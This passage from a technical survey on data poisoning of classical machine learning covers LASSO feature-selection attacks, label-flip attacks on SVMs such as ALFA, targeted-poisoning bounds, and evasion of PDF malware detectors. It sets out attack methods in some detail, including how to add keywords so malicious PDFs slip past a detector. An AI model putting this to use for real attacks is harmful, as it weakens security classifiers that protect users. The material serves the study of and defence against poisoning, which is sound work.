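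$$q_k=\lambda\ \text{ if } w_k>0,\qquad q_k=-\lambda\ \text{ if } w_k<0,\qquad |q_k|\le\lambda\ \text{ if } w_k=0.$$

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) derives these conditions for a version of LASSO that does not divide the loss by n, so its λ is n times as large.

Suppose 100 clean examples have two uncorrelated features, each with a mean square of 1, and the model has no offset. The average product of feature and label is 0.12 for feature 1 and 0.03 for feature 2, and λ is 0.1. LASSO gives feature 1 a weight of 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02. That brings $q_1$ down to 0.1, while $q_2$ stays at 0.03. Both conditions hold, so LASSO selects only feature 1.

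An attacker now adds three points with the features (−3, 3) and the label +1. Each point subtracts 3 from feature 1's total product with the label and adds 3 to feature 2's, so the totals change from 12 and 3 to 3 and 12.

| Added points | Average product, feature 1 | Average product, feature 2 | LASSO selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.030 | feature 1 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.059 | nothing |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.088 | nothing |
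| 3 | 0.029 | 0.117 | feature 2 |

The last row needs checking because the added points also made the two features correlated. Their average product is now −27/103 = −0.262, and the mean square of each is 127/103 = 1.233. With $w_1=0$ and $w_2=0.0134$, $q_2=0.1165-1.233\times0.0134=0.1$, as a selected feature requires, and $q_1=0.0291+0.262\times0.0134=0.033$, which is below λ. LASSO therefore selects only feature 2 at a poisoning ratio of 3%, although the 100 clean examples still favour feature 1 by four to one.

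If the other weights are zero, an attacker who can give feature $k$ the value $a$ needs a poisoning ratio above $(\lambda-q_k)/(a-\lambda)$ to make LASSO select it. For feature 2 with $a = 3$, this threshold is 2.4%. It would be 0.3% if $q_2$ were 0.09. Features that just miss selection therefore need very little poisoning to be selected, and a dataset with thousands of features usually has some of these.

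The formula also shows that the number of points the attacker needs depends on the feasible set. If the system caps features at 1 in absolute value, the attacker needs eight points at (−1, 1) instead of three at (−3, 3). Without a cap, a single point at (−8, 8) is enough.

Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, prove that replacing a single example can make LASSO's weights arbitrarily large. They attribute this to the squared residuals, but find that other convex losses fail in the same way. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (2026) notes that one bad point with extreme feature values also breaks the version of LASSO that uses absolute residuals. Both papers instead use trimmed regression, which leaves out the worst-fitting examples.

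This result doesn't fully carry over to classification, because it depends on a response value that can grow without limit. With labels of −1 and +1, setting every weight and the offset to zero gives an objective of ½. The minimum objective can't be higher than that, so $\|w\|_1$ is at most 1/(2λ) however far away the poisoned point is. A distant point can still determine which weights are non-zero, as the one at (−8, 8) does.

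### The attack of 2015

Xiao and colleagues use gradients to search for harmful points, much as the SVM attack does. Their attacker uses her copy of the clean data to calculate the average loss plus the penalty, and maximises this sum, whereas the SVM attacker used a separate validation set. LASSO minimises this sum when it trains on clean data, so the clean model has the lowest possible value, and poisoning can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

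The attacker therefore raises the training criterion without targeting particular features, and a wrong selection is a by-product. The selection can change even when the criterion barely rises. In the worked example, LASSO swaps its one feature for the other, but the criterion rises only from 0.4998 to 0.5010.

The slope of the attacker's objective W with respect to the attack point is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(f(\hat x_j)-\hat y_j\big)\Big(\hat x_j^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\Big)+\lambda\, r\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c},$$

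where r is the slope of the penalty. For ridge regression r is simply w. For LASSO it is +1 or −1 wherever a weight is non-zero, but the absolute value has a kink at zero, where any slope between −1 and 1 is a valid choice, called a subgradient. With dozens of weights at zero, the attacker would have to explore an enormous set of possible directions.

The optimality conditions hold only if $r_k=q_k/\lambda$, so $r_k$ cannot be chosen freely. Tibshirani proves that $r_k$ is unique even when the LASSO weights are not, because every solution gives the same fitted values.

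As in the SVM attack, differentiating the optimality conditions shows how the weights and the offset respond when the attacker moves the point. Here the linear system is

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Sigma+\lambda v & \mu\\ \mu^\top & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c\\ \partial b/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}=-\frac1n\begin{bmatrix}M\\ w^\top\end{bmatrix},\qquad M=x_cw^\top+(f(x_c)-y_c)\,I.$$

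Here μ is the average input and Σ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$, both over the poisoned training set, and I is the identity matrix. The term v is zero for LASSO, I for ridge and (1 − ρ)I for the elastic net. The two parts of M correspond to the two ways moving the attack point upsets the balance, by changing the point's score and by changing the coordinates that multiply its residual.

The search itself improves on the 2012 attack in several ways:

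- **Several points.** The attacker starts with all her points in place, with fixed labels. She moves each in turn and keeps going round until the objective stops rising. In the 2012 attack, a point stayed where it was once the attacker had added it.
- **Projection.** If a step along the gradient would leave the feasible set, the attacker takes the closest feasible point as her destination.
- **Line search.** She tries the whole move to that destination, then ever smaller fractions of it, until the objective has risen by enough. Each trial means retraining the model, which is fairly quick if she starts from the previous solution. The published algorithm prints this test with the inequality for minimising a function, although the attack maximises one.
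- **Discrete features.** A word count can't rise by 0.3. The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to pick out the most promising features, changes them one at a time in the right direction, and keeps the change that raises the objective most.

In a demonstration with two features, the attack point moved to a maximum of the objective inside the box constraining it, where the classification error was also highest.

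### What happens when the selected set changes

The derivative describes a small move during which no feature enters or leaves the selected set. *Parametric Programming Approach for More Powerful and General Lasso Selective Inference* (2020) gives the condition for this when the labels move along a straight line. The weights change linearly until a selected weight reaches zero or an unselected feature's $|q_k|$ reaches λ, after which a different formula applies. When the features of a point also change, each piece of the weights' path is curved. *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy* (2017) describes an earlier method of this kind, which gradually scales a new data point from zero to its full size while the weights follow smooth pieces between "points of change".

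This limitation is serious because an attack on feature selection succeeds at exactly these points. In the worked example, if the three added points sit at (−a, a) and a grows from zero, feature 1 drops out at a = 0.57 and feature 2 comes in at a = 2.43. Between these values, LASSO selects neither feature. Small moves of the added points leave both weights at zero, so the true gradient is zero, and an attacker who follows it stops there without learning that increasing a further would bring in feature 2.

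The linear system above behaves differently because it covers all d features. It holds the penalty's slope r constant, which is correct for selected features. For an unselected feature, the weight should stay at zero while r changes. To get the exact derivative, the attacker must restrict the system to the selected features. If she applies it as printed, she gets a non-zero direction on the flat stretch. This is wrong as a derivative but useful in the example, since it pushes the points further in the direction they have already shifted the averages. The line search retrains the model before accepting a step, so a misleading direction wastes the attacker's time but can't make her accept a worse point.

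### Malicious PDF files

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files whose features are keyword counts. They collected 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones, and took 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files in chronological order. They randomly drew five pairs of training and test sets from the remaining files, with 300 files in each training set and 5,000 in each test set, and averaged the results.

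They counted at most 20 occurrences of any keyword and divided the counts by 20, so every feature lay between 0 and 1. They chose this cap to restrict the attacker, after checking that it did not hurt accuracy on clean data. They note that without it, an attacker could gain unlimited influence over training by adding more keywords. The reported damage therefore occurred with the cap in place.

The attack added up to 75 poisoned points to the 300 clean ones, making up 20% of the training set. With all 75 added, LASSO's error on 5,000 files rose from about 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage, so most of the effect came from optimising the features.

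A share of 20% is a large budget, but the effect on feature selection appeared much earlier.

### Kuncheva's stability index

To measure that effect, Xiao and colleagues compared the features selected with and without poisoning. A plain count of shared features would mislead, because two random sets also overlap. They used an index by Ludmila Kuncheva that corrects for this. For two sets of k features out of d, with r features in common, it is

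$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

Two sets of 30 keywords drawn at random from 114 share 30 × 30/114 = 7.9 keywords on average, and an overlap of that size gives an index of 0. Identical sets give 1. Sets that share 20 keywords give (20 × 114 − 900)/(30 × 84) = 0.55. Sets with no keywords in common give −0.36, the lowest possible value for sets of this size.

Xiao and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their weights and compared the top 30 and the top 50. For LASSO and the elastic net, the index fell quickly towards zero. They reported that adding less than 5% poisoned files, about 15, was enough to make LASSO's choices almost random. Ridge regression was more resistant, and they suggest that this is because it keeps more features and spreads the weight more evenly among them. Researchers still dispute whether sparsity itself is the weakness.

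The collapse in the index at under 5% poisoning and the tenfold rise in error at 20% are separate findings. A detector can pick very different keywords and still classify most files correctly if several keywords carry much the same information. At small poisoning shares, the fall in the index therefore matters more to people who rely on the list of selected features than to people who use only the predictions.

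Some of the instability may not come from the attack. The averages include pairs of sets selected from different random training samples, which would differ somewhat even without poison. If LASSO gives non-zero weights to fewer than 30 features, zero-weight features must fill the rest of the top 30, and their order is arbitrary. Tibshirani also points out that the LASSO solution need not be unique when features are discrete, as keyword counts are, although it almost certainly is when they vary continuously. In one of his examples, two algorithms solve the same problem with 5 observations and 10 variables, but one selects four variables and the other selects three. The index's fall from its starting value is therefore better evidence of the attack's effect than its final level.

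Xiao and colleagues' attacker disrupted LASSO's feature selection but never tried to make it choose a particular set of keywords. An index of zero means that the poisoned selection overlaps with the clean one no more than expected by chance. Their conclusion that the attacker can almost arbitrarily control feature selection therefore goes further than their measurements.

### Attacking without the training data

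These attacks might have little practical use if they required the detector's own training files, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with surrogate data, using another 300 files in each run. The results were about as bad for the defender as when the attacker had full knowledge.

The attacker's surrogate data, though, came from the same collection of files as the detector's training data, was the same size, and used the same 114 keywords. The attacker also knew which algorithm the detector ran. A real attacker with older files or a different mix of malware might do worse. Still, the experiment shows that keeping the training files secret gives little protection when anyone can collect similar ones.

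Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, found that secrecy can help more when the attacker has a narrower goal. Their attacker wants to make LASSO select one irrelevant feature, using as few poison points as possible. She adds k identical rows in which the chosen feature is 1, all other features are 0 and the label is 1. In their notation, which does not divide by n, each row adds exactly 1 to the feature's total product with the residual, so the number of rows she needs is the gap between that total and λ.

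This attack needs no optimisation, and it lets the attacker control individual features, which the PDF experiment did not test. The hard part is choosing the feature. Deng and colleagues call a feature unstable if LASSO leaves it out on the clean data but a few added rows would bring it in. An attacker who sees the training data can look for the most unstable feature, but one who knows only the distribution has to guess. Deng and colleagues prove that on some Gaussian data this makes the second attacker much weaker.

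They measured how having to guess at the data affects the attack by showing the attacker a random part of it, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. On artificial Gaussian data with 300 examples and 500,000 features, an attacker who saw nothing needed significantly more rows on average than one who saw everything. Results were similar on two gene-expression datasets, one covering 187 smokers with 19,993 genes each and the other 171 patients with 5,748. Even an attacker with half the data could not identify the most unstable gene. On MNIST, where the features are pixels and the data is less noisy, a much smaller share of the data was enough to help the attacker.

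The two papers are compatible because surrogate data can reproduce general patterns but not the chance variation in a particular sample. Xiao and colleagues' attacker benefits from any change that raises the loss, and whatever makes a keyword informative in 300 files probably does so in another 300. Deng and colleagues' attacker needs the irrelevant feature that is easiest to get selected, and with a hundred times as many genes as patients, chance largely determines which gene falls just short of λ.

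However, a bad guess can add only a limited number of rows to the attack. On the smokers' data λ was 9.35, so the total of an unselected gene lies between −9.35 and 9.35. By the rule above, ten rows are enough to make LASSO select any gene whose total is not negative. Even with the worst guess, the attacker needs at most 19 rows, or about 10% of the 187 clean examples.

### Editing the data instead of adding to it

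*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) considers an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can change existing response values, existing features, or both, but cannot add points. The total change must stay within a budget, measured by a norm that may limit the sum of the sizes of all changes ($\ell_1$), their overall length ($\ell_2$) or the largest single change ($\ell_\infty$).

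Her goal is also more specific. She sorts the features into those she wants to suppress, those she wants to promote and those she wants to leave alone, and then minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_k h_k(\hat w_k-\nu_k)^2.$$

To suppress a feature, the attacker sets the target $\nu_k$ to zero and makes $h_k$ positive, which penalizes a large weight. To promote a feature, she makes $h_k$ negative, which rewards a large weight. For the rest, she sets $\nu_k$ to the original weight, since leaving these weights unchanged makes the attack harder to notice.

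Li and colleagues deal with the kink at zero by smoothing it. They give each weight an upper bound $u_k$ on its size, replace the penalty with λ times the sum of these bounds, and add the term $-\frac1t\sum_k\log(u_k^2-w_k^2)$, which grows without limit as a weight approaches its bound. As t increases, the solution approaches the LASSO solution. For any finite t the problem is smooth, and the weights respond to a change in the responses y according to

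$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y}=(X^\top X+D)^{-1}X^\top,\qquad D=\frac1t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{u_k^2+w_k^2}\right).$$

For a selected feature, the entry in D is close to zero when t is large, and the weight moves almost as in ordinary least squares. For an unselected feature, both $u_k$ and $w_k$ are tiny, so the entry is very large and the weight hardly moves. The smoothing therefore separates selected from unselected features automatically. At moderate t, the weights of unselected features still respond slightly, so the gradient does not vanish completely on a flat stretch like the one in the worked example.

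The first test used artificial data with 30 examples and 50 features, ten of which mattered. The attacker edited only the responses, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, and suppressed one chosen weight and raised another while barely changing the rest. This budget was large, since the response vector in such data typically has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 17. Under an $\ell_1$ budget of 5, editing the features worked slightly better than editing the responses, and editing both with a separate budget of 5 for each worked best.

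Li and colleagues then attacked three more realistic problems:

| Problem | Data | What the attacker changed in the model | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octane rating of gasoline from its spectrum (LASSO) | 60 samples, 401 wavelengths | suppressed two important wavelengths, brought in two that had zero weight | r² fell from 0.979 to 0.694 |
| Direction of incoming signals (group LASSO) | 30 sensors, 4 sources, 50 possible directions | hid one real source and created a false one | not measured |
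| Temperature in Brazil from ocean records (sparse group LASSO) | 720 months for training, 403 ocean locations | moved the emphasis from a location near Brazil to another one | r² fell from 0.55 to 0.37 |

(The r² value is the share of the variation in the test data that the model explains. Group LASSO keeps or drops whole groups of features together, and sparse group LASSO also drops single features within a group.)

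These results show that an attacker who can rewrite the data can steer the selection towards a chosen outcome, but outsiders can seldom edit existing records. In the climate example, the attacker could shift each of about 1.7 million entries (six measurements at each of 403 locations over 720 months) by up to 0.2. The octane result comes from a single split that left only 12 samples for testing.

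Li and colleagues also say that the edits to the sensor signals look like normal noise and would be hard to detect. This is doubtful given their own settings, in which the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the attacker could change each measurement by up to 1.5. An operator who knew the sensors' usual noise level would have a fair chance of spotting changes near that limit.

### Feature selection in newer studies

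Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly studies questions other than which features are selected. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* attacks ridge regression and measures the damage as prediction error. It also reports that a well-known later attack on linear regression, by Jagielski and colleagues, uses optimality conditions in a similar way to the 2015 attack. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) considers sparse regression in which an adversary rewrites a fraction of the data, but it analyzes the error in the estimated weights.

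Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial LassoNet* that methods with LASSO's penalty select unstable sets of features when data are noisy or contain spurious correlations. They therefore train a sparse neural network on inputs they deliberately perturb, and report that its selections became 6.3% more reproducible on a coloured version of MNIST. No attacker plants data in this experiment, so the result doesn't show how the network would cope with poisoning.

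The newest experiment on poisoning and feature selection, *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026), seems at first to contradict the PDF results. All four feature reduction methods made the SVM lose less accuracy in every test. Meymani and Razavi-Far trained an SVM and four other classifiers on a dataset with 16 classes, more than 260 features and more than 11,000 samples. In one test they flipped 5% or 15% of the labels, choosing at random among samples near the SVM's boundary. In another they planted a backdoor by making a small fixed change to the features of 20% of the training data and pairing it with a false label. They ran each test with and without feature reduction.

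However, neither attack was designed to mislead the selection step, and LASSO was not one of the four methods. The result suggests that feature selection can help against crude poisoning, while the 2015 attack shows what can happen when the attacker takes the selection into account.

Meymani and Razavi-Far's mitigation score is the drop in accuracy without feature reduction minus the drop with it, so it can be positive even when feature reduction makes the classifier less accurate. If an attack lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% without reduction and from 80% to 75% with it, the score is +5 points, but the classifier with fewer features is less accurate both before and during the attack.

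## Attacks that change only the labels

Many attackers cannot change the features of training points but can influence the labels, which systems often collect from users, hired workers or other software. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in a journal in 2015) gives several examples. Anyone with an account on a collaborative spam filter can mislabel their own messages. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, prompts users to check its classifications. Researchers also train classifiers on data from websites that pay people to run spam campaigns, and the administrators of those sites can falsify that data.

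In the studies below, the attacker relabels existing examples and adds none, so the flip rate is the share of training labels she changes. Each flip replaces a correctly labelled example with a mislabelled one. With the four inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 from the earlier sections and an SVM with C = 1, adding a mislabelled copy of the input 2 moved the boundary to 0.5 and caused no errors. Flipping the label of the original 2 instead reduces the weight to zero and gives every input a score of −1, so the SVM gets both positive inputs wrong.

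Which label the attacker flips also matters. If she flips the label of input 1, which is closer to the boundary, the new boundary lands between 1 and 2, and the SVM gets at most one input wrong.

### Random noise and the 2011 correction

Random label flips resemble careless labelling. At rates well below one half, most of the labels in any region are still right, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. However, *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof by Manwani and Sastry that the hinge loss, which SVMs use, is not robust even to uniform label noise, meaning that a classifier trained on noisy labels can have a different error rate from one trained on clean labels.

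An attacker can choose which labels to flip by searching for the most harmful combination. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied such attacks in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), which they called a preliminary investigation, a year before their attack with optimised points. Their attack generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one that caused the highest test error. It favoured flipping examples that the clean SVM classified confidently. It also drew a random boundary and favoured positive examples on that boundary's positive side and negative examples on its negative side, so that the flips together would tend to rotate the SVM's boundary.

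"Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise" proposes a defence that builds the probability of a flip into the kernel matrix. Suppose each label flips independently with probability μ. The labels enter the SVM's training problem through $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)$. For two different examples, random flips multiply the expected value of $y_iy_j$ by $(1-2\mu)^2$, which is 0.64 when μ = 0.1. For an example paired with itself, the product is always 1. The defence replaces Q with its expected value, which shrinks the off-diagonal entries by this factor and leaves the diagonal unchanged.

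A relatively large diagonal penalizes large coefficients, so training spreads the influence over more examples. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that each example becomes more likely to be a support vector. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* proposes a different countermeasure, motivated by the same concern that an SVM's decisions depend on a small subset of the training data.

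The correction assumes that labels are flipped independently, but an attacker coordinates the flips. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tested their own attack on the corrected SVM. They found that the SVM coped with random noise but still suffered greatly from chosen flips. They gave no figures for this test.

### Choosing the flips to maximise error

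There are about 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels to flip out of 300, and scoring each one requires retraining the SVM. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. Their practical attack, ALFA (adversarial label flip attack), looks for labels that the clean SVM fits badly but a new SVM could fit well. A defender who trains on these labels will get a classifier very different from the clean one.

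Let $\xi_i^0$ and $\xi_i^1$ be the clean SVM's hinge loss on example i with its original label and with the flipped one. Let $\varepsilon_i^0$ and $\varepsilon_i^1$ be the same losses for the new classifier, and let $q_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 if she doesn't. With a budget of L flips, ALFA solves

$$\min_{q,w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\Big[(1-q_i)(\varepsilon_i^0-\xi_i^0)+q_i(\varepsilon_i^1-\xi_i^1)\Big],\qquad \sum_i q_i\le L.$$

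This problem is hard to solve when each $q_i$ must be a whole number, so ALFA lets each $q_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and alternates between two easier problems. It trains the new classifier with the flips fixed, then keeps that classifier fixed and picks the flips that lower the objective most. The process usually converges after 5 to 10 rounds, and took about three seconds on a training set of 300 examples. ALFA then flips the labels with the largest $q_i$.

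The new classifier's losses all start at zero, so in the first round ALFA picks the examples that the clean SVM classifies most confidently. This is almost the same as the much simpler furthest-first rule, which flips the examples furthest from the boundary. Later rounds account for how those flips would change the SVM.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with furthest-first, nearest-first and random flips on ten public datasets. They measured how many labels each method had to flip before the SVM reached an error of 50% on 800 test examples split evenly between the classes, which is no better than guessing. Averaging their figures over the ten datasets, for training sets of 200 examples, gives:

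| Flips needed for 50% error | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

For linear SVMs, the optimisation added almost nothing. Furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten datasets and tied on a fifth, although the paper claims that ALFA needed fewer than the other strategies with both kernels. On the dna dataset, even random flipping needed slightly fewer. An attacker facing a linear SVM could therefore do about as well without optimisation, by mislabelling the most clear-cut cases. A person checking the labels would probably notice these mistakes first.

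Against the RBF kernel, ALFA needed well under half as many flips as random noise. Some of the lowest figures are less alarming than they look. On the covtype dataset, flipping 2.2% of the labels (about four out of 200) was enough, but the plotted error rates for that dataset start at 35% or more, so the SVM was poor to begin with. Increasing the training set from 100 to 300 examples raised the average share of labels ALFA had to flip from 8.0% to 12.6% against the RBF kernel, but lowered it slightly against the linear SVM, from 29.5% to 26.0%.

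### The 2015 follow-up

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert fixed the SVM's penalty constant in advance. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues instead tuned C and the kernel width for each dataset by cross-validation, which makes the defender more realistic. They compared four ways of choosing flips:

- ALFA itself.
- A version that treats labels as continuous numbers and follows a gradient. The gradient comes from the SVM's optimality conditions, as in the attack that moves a point's features.
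- An improved form of the 2011 attack, which tries to turn the boundary through as large an angle as possible. (The printed formula maximises the cosine of that angle, which would do the opposite.)
- A search that builds up groups of flips by trial and error and keeps the groups that do most damage together. This was the slowest.

On artificial data with a curved boundary, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. The main test used five real datasets with 500 training and 500 test examples. At a flip rate of 20%, all four attacks raised the error to close to 50%, while the three simple rules (random, nearest-first and furthest-first) barely reached 30%. Furthest-first again worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against the RBF kernel.

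An RBF kernel limits what an attacker gains by moving a point far away, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who can only flip labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* suggests that a curved boundary may even be easier to distort with a few well-placed flips. The earlier advice about kernels therefore depends on which kind of attack the defender expects.

All of this assumes that the attacker sees the whole training set and can flip any label as easily as any other. The paper leaves attacks with limited knowledge to future work. A spammer with one account, for example, can relabel only her own messages, but most of the best labels to flip may be on other people's messages.

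### Random flips on newer benchmarks

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, under random label flips. They used two ten-class datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format. For each dataset they trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000, replacing a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

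| Dataset and learner | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

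The random forest lost the least accuracy, at most 0.75 percentage points. Logistic regression lost up to 7 points and the linear SVM up to 6.6. All the results come from a single random seed, and an accuracy of about 84% on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the random forest's small changes may be noise. Before any labels were flipped, the linear SVM was 6 points behind logistic regression on both datasets. Both learners draw linear boundaries, so the SVM's settings probably suited the data badly, and its losses may not be typical of a well-tuned linear SVM.

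Khan and Abusaqer warn against concluding that random forests resist poisoning in general, and arithmetic supports them. When 20% of labels are flipped at random across nine wrong classes, a 4 in the training set keeps its label 80% of the time and becomes a 9 only about 2% of the time, so the correct label still dominates. But 20% of the 8,000 training labels is 1,600, and each digit has only about 800 training images, so an attacker with the same budget could relabel every 4 as a 9 and every 9 as a 4. Any learner that fits those labels well, including a random forest, would then get nearly all the 4s and 9s wrong, about a fifth of the test set. Random flips measure how well a learner tolerates careless labelling, and the damage they do is only a lower limit on what an intelligent attacker could achieve with the same number of changes.

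### The fewest flips that could change one answer

The attackers described so far want to raise the overall error. A loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data cares only about the decision on her own application. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how many labels such an attacker would have to change. They assume she knows that the victim uses a linear classifier but doesn't know which one or how the victim trains it.

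For a target input $x_t$ and a wanted answer $y_t$, they define the robustness r of a dataset as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives $x_t$ the answer $y_t$. Since the changed labels must match that classifier's predictions, this is the same as

$$r=\min_{f\ \text{linear},\ f(x_t)=y_t}\ \#\{i: f(x_i)\ne y_i\}.$$

In other words, r is the fewest training mistakes that a linear classifier can make while giving the wanted answer.

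The value of r can be smaller than the number of labels an attacker must flip to change a particular SVM's prediction. In the four-point example, suppose the attacker wants the input 0.5 classified as −1. A boundary at 0.7 does this and fits all four clean labels, so r is zero. But the SVM trained on those labels puts its boundary at 0 and classifies 0.5 as +1. The attacker must flip at least one label to change this prediction, and flipping the label of the input 1 is enough.

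#### Why finding the number is hard

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all datasets. They prove this by translating the vertex cover problem into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover of a network is a set of nodes (vertices) that includes at least one end of every link, and finding the smallest one is known to be NP-hard.

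For a network with n nodes, the translation uses n + 1 features. Node i becomes a training example labeled −1, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A link between nodes i and j becomes an example labeled +1, with 1s in positions i, j and n + 1. The target has a 1 only in position n + 1, and the attacker wants the model to classify it as −1.

The argument is simplest for classifiers with no offset. Giving the target a negative score requires $w_{n+1}<0$. A link example that keeps its label requires $w_i+w_j+w_{n+1}\ge0$, so $w_i$ and $w_j$ can't both be negative. A node example that keeps its label −1 must have a negative weight. The attacker therefore has to flip at least one end of every link, and the nodes she flips form a vertex cover. Flipping a link example instead doesn't reduce the number of flips, since she could flip one of its ends. Conversely, flipping the nodes in any vertex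 cover gives a successful attack, with a weight of 3 for each node in the cover and −1 for everything else.

The published proof allows an offset b but does not account for it at this step. With b = −10, a weight of 6 for every node and 0 for the last feature, all the original labels fit and the target comes out negative without any flips. Adding n + 1 copies of the all-zero input with the label +1 repairs the argument, so the theorem still holds. These copies force b to be at least zero unless the attacker flips all of them, which takes more flips than flipping every node.

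#### Bounds on fifteen datasets

Computing r exactly is infeasible for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add up the minimums. A classifier that gives the wanted answer must make at least the minimum number of mistakes for each part, so the sum can't exceed r.

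The upper bound on r comes from training a classifier on the original examples plus copies of the target with the wanted label, using more copies than there are original examples. If the classifier gives the target the wanted label, it gets at least r of the original examples wrong. The bound is the lowest such count over ten runs.

They computed both bounds for every test input in 15 datasets. The average upper bound ranged from under 1% of the training labels, for telling handwritten 4s from 0s, to about 32% for a set of loan records. In one digit example, changing two of 1,404 training labels from "0" to "4" was enough for some linear classifier to misclassify a test image of a "0" as a "4". For other test digits, one change was enough.

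The lower bounds are much less informative, averaging below one label on 11 of the 15 datasets. Many parts contribute nothing to the sum because small parts are easy to fit, particularly when there are hundreds of features. For one set of film reviews, the average lower and upper bounds were 0.96 and 1,758 labels, which barely narrow down the true figure.

Gupta and colleagues also made the label changes behind their upper bounds and trained new classifiers on the changed labels. On the five datasets with the lowest upper bounds (about 4% of labels or less), the new classifier gave the intended answer for only 17% to 55% of the test inputs. The digits, which had looked the most fragile, had the lowest success rate. On eight other datasets the attack worked at least 93% of the time, but it required changing between 13% and 32% of the labels.

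The definition can also make an attack look harder than it is. The figure r counts every training label that the chosen linear classifier gets wrong, including labels that no linear classifier could fit along with the rest, although a real SVM tolerates such errors. IP-RELABEL, an older tool that uses knowledge of the victim's model and loss function, selected an average of only 67 labels to change on the same film reviews. Retraining after those changes gave the wanted answer 61% of the time.

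## How regularisation affects poisoning and evasion

Most of the experiments described so far vary the attack and keep the learner's settings fixed. The setting a defender can change most easily is the strength of regularisation, λ (for an SVM, a larger λ corresponds to a smaller C). Published results differ on whether stronger regularisation reduces or increases the damage from poisoning.

### Evasion and poisoning on the same classifier

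Biggio and colleagues also tried evasion on the kind of digit classifier they had poisoned, a linear SVM with C = 1. They changed the pixels of a correctly classified image of a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the total change in grey levels to 5,000, about 2.5% of the largest possible change, and the image crossed the decision boundary before reaching that limit. The attack did not affect how the SVM classified other images, whereas a single poisoned image had raised the error across the whole test set to as much as 20%.

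Neither digit experiment varied C, but Biggio and colleagues did in a test of evasion on PDF files. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, each described by about 100 keyword counts, and split them at random into training and test halves five times. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a malicious file but could not remove any. They set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files and measured success by the share of malicious files that got through.

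Nearly all the malicious PDFs evaded the linear SVM after the attacker added only 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attacker repeats the keyword that counts most strongly towards "harmless" (usually /Linearized) until its count reaches the cap, then moves on to the next.

C probably mattered so little because stronger regularisation shrinks the file's score along with the weights. If it halves both, each added keyword lowers the score half as much, but the score has only half as far to fall. Regularisation makes a linear classifier harder to evade only if it changes the relative sizes of the weights.

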